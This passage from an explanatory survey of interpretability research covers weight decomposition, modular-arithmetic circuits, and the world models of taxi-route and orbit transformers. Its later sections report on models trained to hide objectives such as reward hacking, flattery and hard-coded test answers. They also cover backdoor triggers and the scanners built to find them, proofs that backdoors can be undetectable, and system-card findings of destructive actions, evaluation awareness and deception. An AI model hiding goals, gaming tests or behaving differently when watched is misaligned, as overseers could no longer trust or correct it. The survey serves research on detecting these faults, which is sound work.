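The team checked these steps by removing pieces. Removing the output of the third layer's attention reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.02 and raised the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicted a closing bracket, but the wrong kind. Removing the two most influential neuron pieces reduced the probability of ">" to 0.046, and again some of the lost probability went to other closing marks.

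This is a good partial explanation, and experiments confirmed its predictions. But the full graph has 158 pieces, for a task that a programmer could code in a few lines, and the researchers couldn't work out what one of the attention pieces was for. The graph shows which pieces influence which others but not the exact function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

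A smaller graph would be easier to understand but could be badly misleading. For "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and six pieces are enough to raise this to 0.895. Four carry the information that a princess is female, and two respond to the verb "lost". These six pieces seem to explain the prediction completely, and they also work for "The lady lost".

The team then searched for harmful combinations of the pieces that this small graph left out, and found some that reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to produce the word when everything else is off, but in the real model other pieces push towards other words, and their effect has to be cancelled. A more robust graph needed 150 pieces, and harmful combinations still reduced the probability to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues think much earlier research on circuits probably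 has the same weakness, because it tests a circuit by switching everything else off at once.

### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece's function has been identified correctly, changing the piece should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with a piece in the third layer that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but has little or no activity on colons elsewhere. They kept its reading direction V and replaced its writing direction U with one that strongly favours the letter "o". The edited model then tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces, ":o".

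The edit worked because the researchers knew what the piece read and what it wrote. To see whether this knowledge gave them an advantage, they compared the edit with LoRA, a common way to retrain a model that takes little compute. With 947 examples, LoRA produced the same change with fewer side effects than the edit. With only 10, it had fewer side effects in text near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers also acknowledge that they picked an easy case, since the model had several pieces that dealt almost exclusively with emoticons. For now, the edit is more useful as evidence that they correctly identified what the piece does than as a practical way to change a model.

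### Cheaper and larger versions

Most of VPD's compute goes to splitting the entire model, which is wasteful for someone who cares about only one ability. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes a method that splits only the part of the model that handles chosen text. The method has to reproduce the model's output on that text from a few pieces. On ordinary text, it can also use a catch-all matrix, which holds everything else and nobody tries to explain.

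They used it on the same four-layer model to extract everything that processes CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computing needed for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A model made of only those pieces predicted CSS fairly well but failed at everything else, often repeating "the" when given English.

Vigouroux and Sharkey ran their most striking test on a 12-layer model with 85 million weights, not counting the word tables. Python programmers usually import two popular libraries with the lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The researchers found pieces specific to each line and swapped the writing directions of two pairs. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its output on most other text barely changed. Training had not prepared the pieces for swapping, so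 this is stronger evidence than a test that only removes pieces.

The paper notes, however, that short memorised phrases are among the easiest targets. It also warns that a model may have two mechanisms for the same task, and the method could find one and leave the other in the catch-all matrix. An engineer who removed the mechanism the method found might think the model had lost an ability when a backup was still there.

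Cao and colleagues used a different method for larger models, called activation-supported parameter decomposition. It links each piece of a weight matrix to one entry in a dictionary of activations, and the piece is active only when that entry is. It also learns from the matrix's own output, whereas VPD learns from the output of the whole model, which may be dozens of layers away.

The comparison of the methods covered one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. A language model saw four passages that activated one piece and a fifth that activated a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. In Qwen, it was right 57% of the time for the new method's pieces and 22% for VPD's, compared with 20% for guessing. The new method also allowed much better targeted edits. Removing its pieces tied to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, compared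 with 0.9 times for VPD.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks because Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that made VPD's claims so strong. Their pieces don't have to add up to the original weights, and the unneeded pieces don't have to be removable in any combination. They report that adding these requirements had mixed or negative effects on their scores. But those scores measure how easy each piece is to describe and edit, so pieces can score well even if the full set doesn't account for what the matrix does. VPD's low scores also come from the developers of a rival method, so it would be useful to see VPD's own developers try it on a large model.

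### Networks trained to be readable

Another option is to train a network that is easier to understand. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, published by OpenAI researchers in November 2025, describes transformers trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, and the circuits for simple tasks are small enough for a person to follow.

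At a given size, making the weights sparser made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The approach also produces a new model instead of explaining an existing one, so a company would have to accept a weaker product to benefit from it now. The paper does include early results on using sparse models to interpret ordinary ones.

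### The distance to models in use

Mistral's Large 4 is about 16,000 times the size of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues split, and the part it uses for a single token is nearly 800 times as large. Cao and colleagues split only one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, with about 0.2% of the model's weights. The largest model they split in full was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019.

Tools that read activations have come much closer to models in use than tools that split weights have, since Anthropic applied its graphs to a commercial model. More computing power would help the tools that split weights, but it wouldn't solve every problem. If the number of pieces grew in proportion to the number of weights, Large 4 would have about 370 million pieces, but nobody knows whether the number would grow that way. Vigouroux and Sharkey also point out that there is no ground truth for large models. Researchers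 can check the pieces of a toy network against mechanisms they already know, but they would have to rely on indirect tests to judge the pieces of a large language model.

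## Can a network be right for reasons nobody expected?

Researchers have looked inside several networks that were almost always correct and found that they worked differently from how a person would, although people tend to assume that a network giving correct answers works roughly as they would. Some of the unexpected mechanisms were reliable, while others failed as soon as conditions changed.

### Adding on a circle

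Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied small one-layer transformers that had learned to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12. A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total reached 113 or more. The transformers instead turned each number into an angle and added the angles using trigonometry.

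Here is the method for 8 + 6 on an ordinary clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 6 becomes 180 degrees. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6. Two standard identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

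This is the point at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores each hour by the cosine of the angle between that hour and this point. The right answer, 2, scores 1, and its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the clock, the neighbours would each score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the answer.

The network avoids this by doing the same sum on several circles that turn at different speeds. On a circle that turns five times as fast, each hour is 150 degrees, and 1 and 3 score −0.87. The total over both circles is 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other hour. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight such speeds in their networks.

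The outputs did not show when this mechanism developed. The networks first memorised their training examples, and only much later did they quite suddenly become accurate on new sums. This pattern is known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the mechanism in the weights and found that it had been growing gradually before the sudden improvement.

### Two methods with the same answers

Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks with a similar structure often use a different method. They called the first method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza method skips the multiplication and simply adds the two points:

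(−0.5, −0.87) + (−1, 0) = (−1.5, −0.87)

The result lies at 210 degrees, halfway between 240 and 180. Other pairs that make 2 o'clock, such as 1 and 1 or 11 and 3, give points at 30 degrees, on the opposite side of the circle. Every pair that makes 2 therefore falls on the same line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The rest of the network only has to work out which line the point is on.

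Unlike the Clock, this method can't identify the sum of two numbers that are opposite each other on the clock. The numbers 10 and 4 also make 2, but their points add up to (0, 0), which is on every line. With 113 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs give a weak signal, so the network has to rely on its other circles.

A Clock and a Pizza can give identical answers, but the scores behind the answers differ. In a Pizza, the score for the right answer depends heavily on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues used a measure that is higher when this distance matters less, and got 0.85 for a Clock network and 0.17 for a Pizza network. Checking only whether the Clock's formulas fit the scores would have been less specific. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested those formulas on artificial scores that followed the Pizza method exactly, and they still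 explained 81% of the variation, which someone who expected a Clock could easily have taken as confirmation.

Later research has extended these early results on tiny networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that the different networks share a more abstract algorithm. If so, the Clock and the Pizza may be more alike than they seem.

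The network in *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) turns modular multiplication into addition by working with exponents. If the numbers wrap around at 7, for example, 3² is 2 and 3³ is 6, so multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. The network's pattern at first looked much messier than the one for addition, which the paper attributes to analyzing it with a mathematical tool suited to addition. The pattern was simple when analyzed with a tool suited to multiplication.

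Circles also turn up in language models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues showing that Llama-3.1-8B uses one addition mechanism for months, weekdays and 24-hour times. The mechanism's circles repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The paper argues that finding such a general mechanism is a reason to trust the model on untested sums, provided the same mechanism still controls the output.

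### A right answer and a wrong account of it

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in yet another way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to trace how it adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One path estimates the total at around 92. The other computes from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

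In this simplified picture, the method always works if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true total. If the estimate for the same sum had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the answer would have been wrong by ten. Getting 36 + 59 right doesn't show how often the estimate is that far off.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers had traced a different one.

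The model's explanation may not have been deceptive. Its training text contains many explanations of carrying the 1 but no description of what its own weights do, so it learned how people explain addition separately from how to add. We should therefore treat such an explanation as a guess about the mechanism, however sensible it sounds. The model gave this explanation after its answer, so the example doesn't establish how far to trust a chain of thought, which comes before the answer. The traced paths are also uncertain, since an attribution graph can misdescribe the model.

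### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, but no map. One model learned from the shortest routes, and another from routes that wandered at random.

On pairs of places that were not in its training data, the shortest-route model found the true shortest path 97% of the time. Most people would conclude that it had learned the street plan. The researchers then introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, and counted how many routes were still valid:

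| Chance of a forced turn at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The team also drew the street map that each model's directions implied. Even for the random-route model, the map had streets with impossible directions and streets that passed over others. As a check, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the rate the model made them, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true street map.

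For the random-route model, this conclusion now seems wrong. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could read the taxi's position from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They could also predict which intersection a legal turn led to in 89% of cases. To check that the model uses this information, they edited its activations to move the taxi to another intersection next to its destination. At 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then usually chose the right turn for the new position.

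The random-route model therefore had a good map but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position on it. It stores thousands of intersections in superposition, so when the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for a different one can become stronger. The model then gives a turn that doesn't exist at the taxi's actual location. The signal was especially weak late in long trips when the destination was still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of those the model normally processes but 5.4% of those in the test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout each trip, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

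*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already adjusted the test to separate these two kinds of failure. It used trips that needed no more long-range planning than the training routes, so mistakes would be more likely to come from a bad map.

The original conclusion holds up better for the shortest-route model. Beckmann and colleagues could read the position to the same standard at only 12.7% of its intersections, and predict the next intersection in 23.5% of cases. Both models' outputs were therefore misleading about the quality of their maps. The shortest-route model was very good at finding routes despite having a poor map, and the other model had a good map even though its directions implied a tangle of flyovers.

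### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did a similar experiment with planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

The team then trained the model a little further to output the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A model that already used the law should have learned the new task from a few examples, but this one learned it badly. The team searched for a formula to match its force predictions on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which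 doesn't depend on distance. The same search found the correct law when they ran it on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The researchers found a related shortcut in models that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they trained one to output the whole board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the list of legal moves unchanged. Two boards with the same legal moves require the same output in the original training, so that training does little to teach a model to distinguish them.

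These tests show how a model extends what it has learned to a new task, but not how it did the original one. To find out, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looks inside orbit models. It traces part of the problem to how the earlier model received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols. The model had to learn from scratch which symbols stood for neighbouring positions, and it learned this only roughly.

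Liu and colleagues then trained new models on ordinary coordinates and varied how many past positions each model could use. With 100 positions, the activations contained the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less exactly (about 0.9). With only two positions, they contained the force almost exactly (0.999) and the ellipse less exactly. The first model's representation resembles Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the second's resembles Newton's explanation of them by a force.

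The Kepler-like models made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. An engineer should therefore prefer them for ordinary orbits. If a passing star pulled the planet off its ellipse, a model that only continued the curve would go wrong. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models would predict better in unfamiliar situations like this. Their measurements show that the activations contain these quantities, but don't prove that the models use them.

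### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose behaviour can be checked completely. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and gives its colour, so its outputs together make a picture of a skull. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring. The researchers trained the second network, which had the same arrangement of neurons, in the usual way to copy the first network's picture.

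The two skulls look identical. Many neurons in the Picbreeder network treat the left and right sides alike, and changing a single weight can smoothly open the mouth. The neurons of the trained copy form an irregular patchwork, and changing one of its weights usually distorts the skull and breaks its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's structure a fractured entangled representation, meaning that the network handles one regularity in several places and mixes up things that should be independent.

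They suggest that large language models may have the same problem, but their evidence for this is much weaker. For example, GPT-3 could correctly add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, but nobody knows whether its internal organisation improved or it simply learned to cover more cases.

Two members of the team have since tested whether the organisation matters when a network learns something new. A small example shows why it could. Both of these networks turn any number into its distance from zero:

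y = k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))

y = a × ReLU(x) + b × ReLU(−x)

If k, a and b are all 1, the two networks give the same output for every input. Suppose a developer retrains both to double their output, using only positive numbers and allowing only k, a and b to change. In the first network k becomes 2, so an input of −3 now gives 6, but in the second only a changes, so −3 still gives 3. No test of the outputs before retraining could have revealed this difference.

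In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks on part of their inputs, switching between an old target and a new one. The well-organised networks kept much more of their original behaviour on the remaining inputs than conventionally trained ones. They lost this advantage if the new target didn't fit their organisation or was too far from the old one. The well-organised networks were hand-built or taken from Picbreeder, so the result doesn't show how to produce a large language model organised like this.

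### Does the mechanism matter if the answers are right?

For some networks, only their behaviour on the inputs they will actually receive matters. The adding networks have 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and a computer can check them all in moments. If every answer is right, a user has no reason to care whether the network is a Clock or a Pizza. The same is true of the skull, as long as nobody wants to retrain the network.

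Adding on a circle is at least as strange as anything in the taxi models, so strangeness alone isn't a reason to distrust a mechanism. The adding networks and the shortest-route model both looked nearly perfect on familiar inputs, but only the adding networks had a method that worked in general. Vafa and colleagues followed good practice by testing the taxi models on new pairs of places, and the models passed. Nobody could have predicted that the models would fail on detours without realising that detours were among the inputs that mattered.

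A model that acts step by step can also lead itself into situations its training hardly covered, because its earlier outputs become part of its next input. The random-route model had this problem on long trips, even when no closed road forced it to turn.

The engineer would be partly right to reply that these cases call for better tests rather than a look inside the model, since researchers discovered the detour failure without opening it. But tests of the outputs also led them to blame the random-route model's map. Someone who accepted that diagnosis would have tried to teach the model the streets, when its real problem was keeping track of where it was.

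Knowing the mechanism also helps people choose what to test. An engineer who knows that a network adds by the Pizza method would try numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, and one who knows about Claude's two paths would look for sums where the estimate could be off by 5 or more. These sums aren't especially hard for a person, so someone who knew only the network's outputs would have no particular reason to try them.

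## Can inspection find a hidden fault?

Someone inspecting a new model doesn't yet know how it works or whether anything is wrong with it. To measure how well such inspections work, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask people or programs to find it without telling them what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether human teams could find a hidden objective in a language model. They trained the model to exploit flaws in how training scores its answers, which researchers call reward hacking, and then to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

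That result is encouraging, but it covers only one model. The score alone doesn't show how much the teams learned from the model's internals rather than from its behaviour or training data. The same people also can't repeat the search with different tools, because they now know the answer.

### An audit of 56 altered models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language model, which can start afresh as often as necessary. They made versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters the user, another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third passes the tests for impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected answers.

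The team made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. To instil a behaviour, they trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The altered models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the team also trained them not to. One method trained the model to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and a stronger one also penalised answers that did.

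The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the altered model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. The team ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| What the investigator could use | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
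|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, and raw text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Chat, and messages the model writes as if it were the user | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, and answers whose opening words someone else chooses | No | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools work from the model's outputs. They helped only when another language model wrote many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it seldom used the tools well. In two-thirds of the runs where it could use raw text, the investigator never did.

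Tools that use a model's internals had mixed results. These tools included sparse autoencoders, steering and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Steering towards honesty did the most harm because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

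Useful evidence didn't always lead to the right answer either. In the model that hard-codes test answers, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for hard-coded answers. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can look good when researchers test it alone and still not help anyone reach a conclusion.

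The autoencoder had one clear success. With chat alone, the investigator discovered a model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, and with the autoencoder it did so in 8. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two tools that use only outputs.

These results don't show that internals are useless for auditing. Several of the internal tools read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, and a behaviour that none of those prompts provoked may have left little trace in those activations. A more capable investigator might also make better use of the evidence. In other ways, the test was easier than a real inspection, because the investigator knew that each model had a hidden behaviour and had ten guesses to identify it. Since every model had a planted behaviour, the success rates also don't measure how often the investigator would report a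 hidden behaviour in a normal model.

### Searching for a trigger

A backdoor is harder to find than flattery because the model behaves normally until its trigger appears in the input. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft built to find triggers without knowing what they are or what they do. It works in four steps:

- It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger.
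- It picks out pieces of text that keep recurring in these outputs.
- It ranks the pieces by three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and it no longer gives its usual answer.
- It tries the ten best candidates on a set of prompts and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

The team tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 models that had learned to repeat one hostile sentence when the trigger appeared, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, which are harder to detect because their output varies.

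Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. If the true rate were 10%, a sample of 13 would still contain no false alarms about a quarter of the time. But a false alarm would do fairly little harm here, since the scanner supplies a suspected trigger that anyone can try. Misses are more worrying. In the five models the scanner missed, its best candidate triggers had almost no effect, so the results looked much like those for a clean model.

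Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner needs the model files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test triggers that depend on context instead of a fixed phrase.

Another method looks for the general topic of a trigger instead of its exact words. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied it to a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Phrases about deployment came first in the results, although none of them set off the backdoor. An inspector would know where to look next but would not yet have proof of a fault.

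### Reading a trigger from the weights

Both of these methods run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger using only the weights. It applies to models fine-tuned (trained further) from a base model that the inspector trusts. Subtracting the base weights from the suspect weights leaves only the changes that fine-tuning made. The method then measures how strongly those changes act on each token in the vocabulary.

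The raw measurements are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same tokens whatever it teaches. Khilar compared two unrelated clean models and found that their rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The solution is to compare the suspect with several clean models fine-tuned from the same base:

standard score = (suspect's measurement − clean average) ÷ clean standard deviation

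Suppose "the" measures 20 in the suspect model, while clean models average 19 with a standard deviation of 2. Its standard score is 0.5. If "ledger" measures 6 in the suspect model, while clean models average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its standard score is 8, so "ledger" is the token to investigate. In one of Khilar's experiments, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

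The method Khilar tests ranked a token from the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the larger with about 360 million weights, and flagged none of six clean models. Khilar also shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Reading weights this way may not work as well on large models. In an earlier study that Khilar cites, a detector that used only weights scored a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

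Finding the trigger also doesn't show how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar gap when it used sparse autoencoders to study models with 1 and 8 billion weights, in which a trigger switched the model from English to French or German. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Ablating certain other features did suppress it. An engineer who removed the feature that best detects a trigger could therefore leave the backdoor in place.

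### What a saboteur can hide

Better tools might find more backdoors, but some are undetectable by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier. In the paper's example, a bank needs a network to approve or reject loans. A dishonest trainer keeps a secret key and can use it to alter any application very slightly so that the network approves it.

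"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves separate results for a bank that can only query the network and for one that has the weights. In the query-only case, the trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, and no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered network and the original differ. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security already does.

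If the bank has the weights, the theorem covers a much narrower range of networks. It applies to two methods of training, one called random Fourier features and the other for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer of random features. In both cases the trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers. For any efficient test that the bank could run on the weights, the theorem states:

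|P(flags a backdoored network) − P(flags a clean network)| is negligible

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, and "negligible" means too small to matter in practice. An efficient test that catches 90% of the backdoored networks must therefore also flag about 90% of the clean ones. The bank gains no advantage even if it sees the training data and the random numbers.

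The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard. For random Fourier features, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which is as hard as lattice problems that cryptographers rely on. For the ReLU networks, it is sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a faint pattern in random data. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but researchers have tried to solve them efficiently and failed.

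For the networks it covers, the theorem shows that no efficient inspection can reliably certify a network from an untrusted trainer. It doesn't show that someone can hide a backdoor equally well in a large language model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectability to a class of deep networks, but the design of these networks is also restricted.

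The theorem also leaves the bank other ways to protect itself. It could supply the random numbers and require proof that the trainer used them, although such proofs take a lot of computation. Or it could add noise to each application, which can disrupt a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that adding noise works only if the bank knows roughly how large the trainer's alterations are.

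### Why this doesn't settle ordinary training

The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that a skilled saboteur can construct a network with a fault that nobody can find, but it doesn't show that such faults arise when nobody intends them.

Even many deliberate attackers can't use this kind of concealment. Attackers usually plant a backdoor in a language model by poisoning, which means adding training examples that pair the trigger with the response they want. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker can't make the rule for what counts as a trigger cryptographically hard to recover if that rule enters training only through the labels on such examples.

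The argument is short. Let S be the attacker's labelled examples, Train(S) the model that results from them, and B a check of whether a model misbehaves on an input x. Then the function

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a reconstruction of the trigger rule. If the backdoor responds correctly to all but 1% of triggers and all but 1% of other inputs, h is wrong at most 1% of the time. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker had can run the same training and get an equally good reconstruction. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, training can't install it in the first place.

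Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights gave the same result. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

Kaneko's result doesn't conflict with the 2022 theorem, because Goldwasser and colleagues' saboteur plants the backdoor through the random numbers instead of the labels. The result offers an inspector limited reassurance, because the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and someone with a suspicious model usually has none. Kaneko states that reconstructing a trigger rule is a separate problem from detecting a backdoor.

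It therefore matters who trained the model. A company that downloads weights from a stranger has to consider a saboteur who could evade any test. A company that trains its own model has more control over the training process, but it may still be unable to understand the model, even though nobody tried to hide anything in it. In that case, the obstacle is a lack of good methods, as with ARC's 432-weight network, and no theorem rules out better ones.

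### What developers examine before release

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's cards show that inspecting a model's internals has begun to contribute to these tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical ways to investigate the model's behaviour.

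Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. By June, Anthropic was reporting that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If that is right, teaching the model which actions are forbidden might not help much, because it already represents that information. However, the finding depends on how the analysts interpreted the model's activations.

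Inspecting a model's internals can also help show whether a test is realistic. Models sometimes produce reasoning that identifies a situation as a test, and a model that behaves well only in tests could be dangerous in use. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed this evaluation awareness in writing much more than earlier models did. The Mythos 5 card also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and adds that it doesn't always appear in what the model writes, so counting written remarks alone would underestimate how often a model recognises a test.

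When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being in a test, the model became more deceptive. This inspection produced evidence that the ordinary tests had missed. The company described the result as moderately concerning but still released the model.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. Its summary also says that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. That comparison is reasonable, but it depends on the judgement about Fable 5 being right. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi had agreed with releasing Opus 4.6 but argued that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not reach the right answer for Opus 5.

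System cards can't show how well the inspections work, because a developer examining a new model can count the faults it finds but not the ones it misses. Researchers can count misses only in tests with planted faults, so they need to know whether planted faults resemble real ones.

### Planted faults and unplanned ones

Planted faults are probably easier to find than faults that arise on their own. Researchers usually add them by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, interpretable part of the model's representations, and warn that a fault that developed more gradually could be harder to detect.

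The most successful tools also tended to work by recovering traces of that extra training. Microsoft's scanner relies on backdoored models repeating the poisoned examples they were trained on. One of the AuditBench models gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and no internal tool helped to discover this. But when the model was made to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, in models with the weaker training against confession. A fault that nobody planted may not come from such a set of examples. Khilar's method also requires subtracting a clean version of the model, which may not exist for such a fault.

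A tool's success rate at finding planted faults depends heavily on how researchers planted them. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of AuditBench models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. The success rate fell to 22.2% on the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, and nobody knows which group is closer to the faults of future models.

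Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench trained its models to resist questioning, a protection that ordinary defects don't have. For example, simple detours exposed the fault in the taxi model that lost track of its position. The success rate on real faults could therefore be higher or lower than the rate on planted ones. A tool that misses even the easiest planted faults is unlikely to be reliable in practice, but one that finds them still needs to be tested on natural faults.

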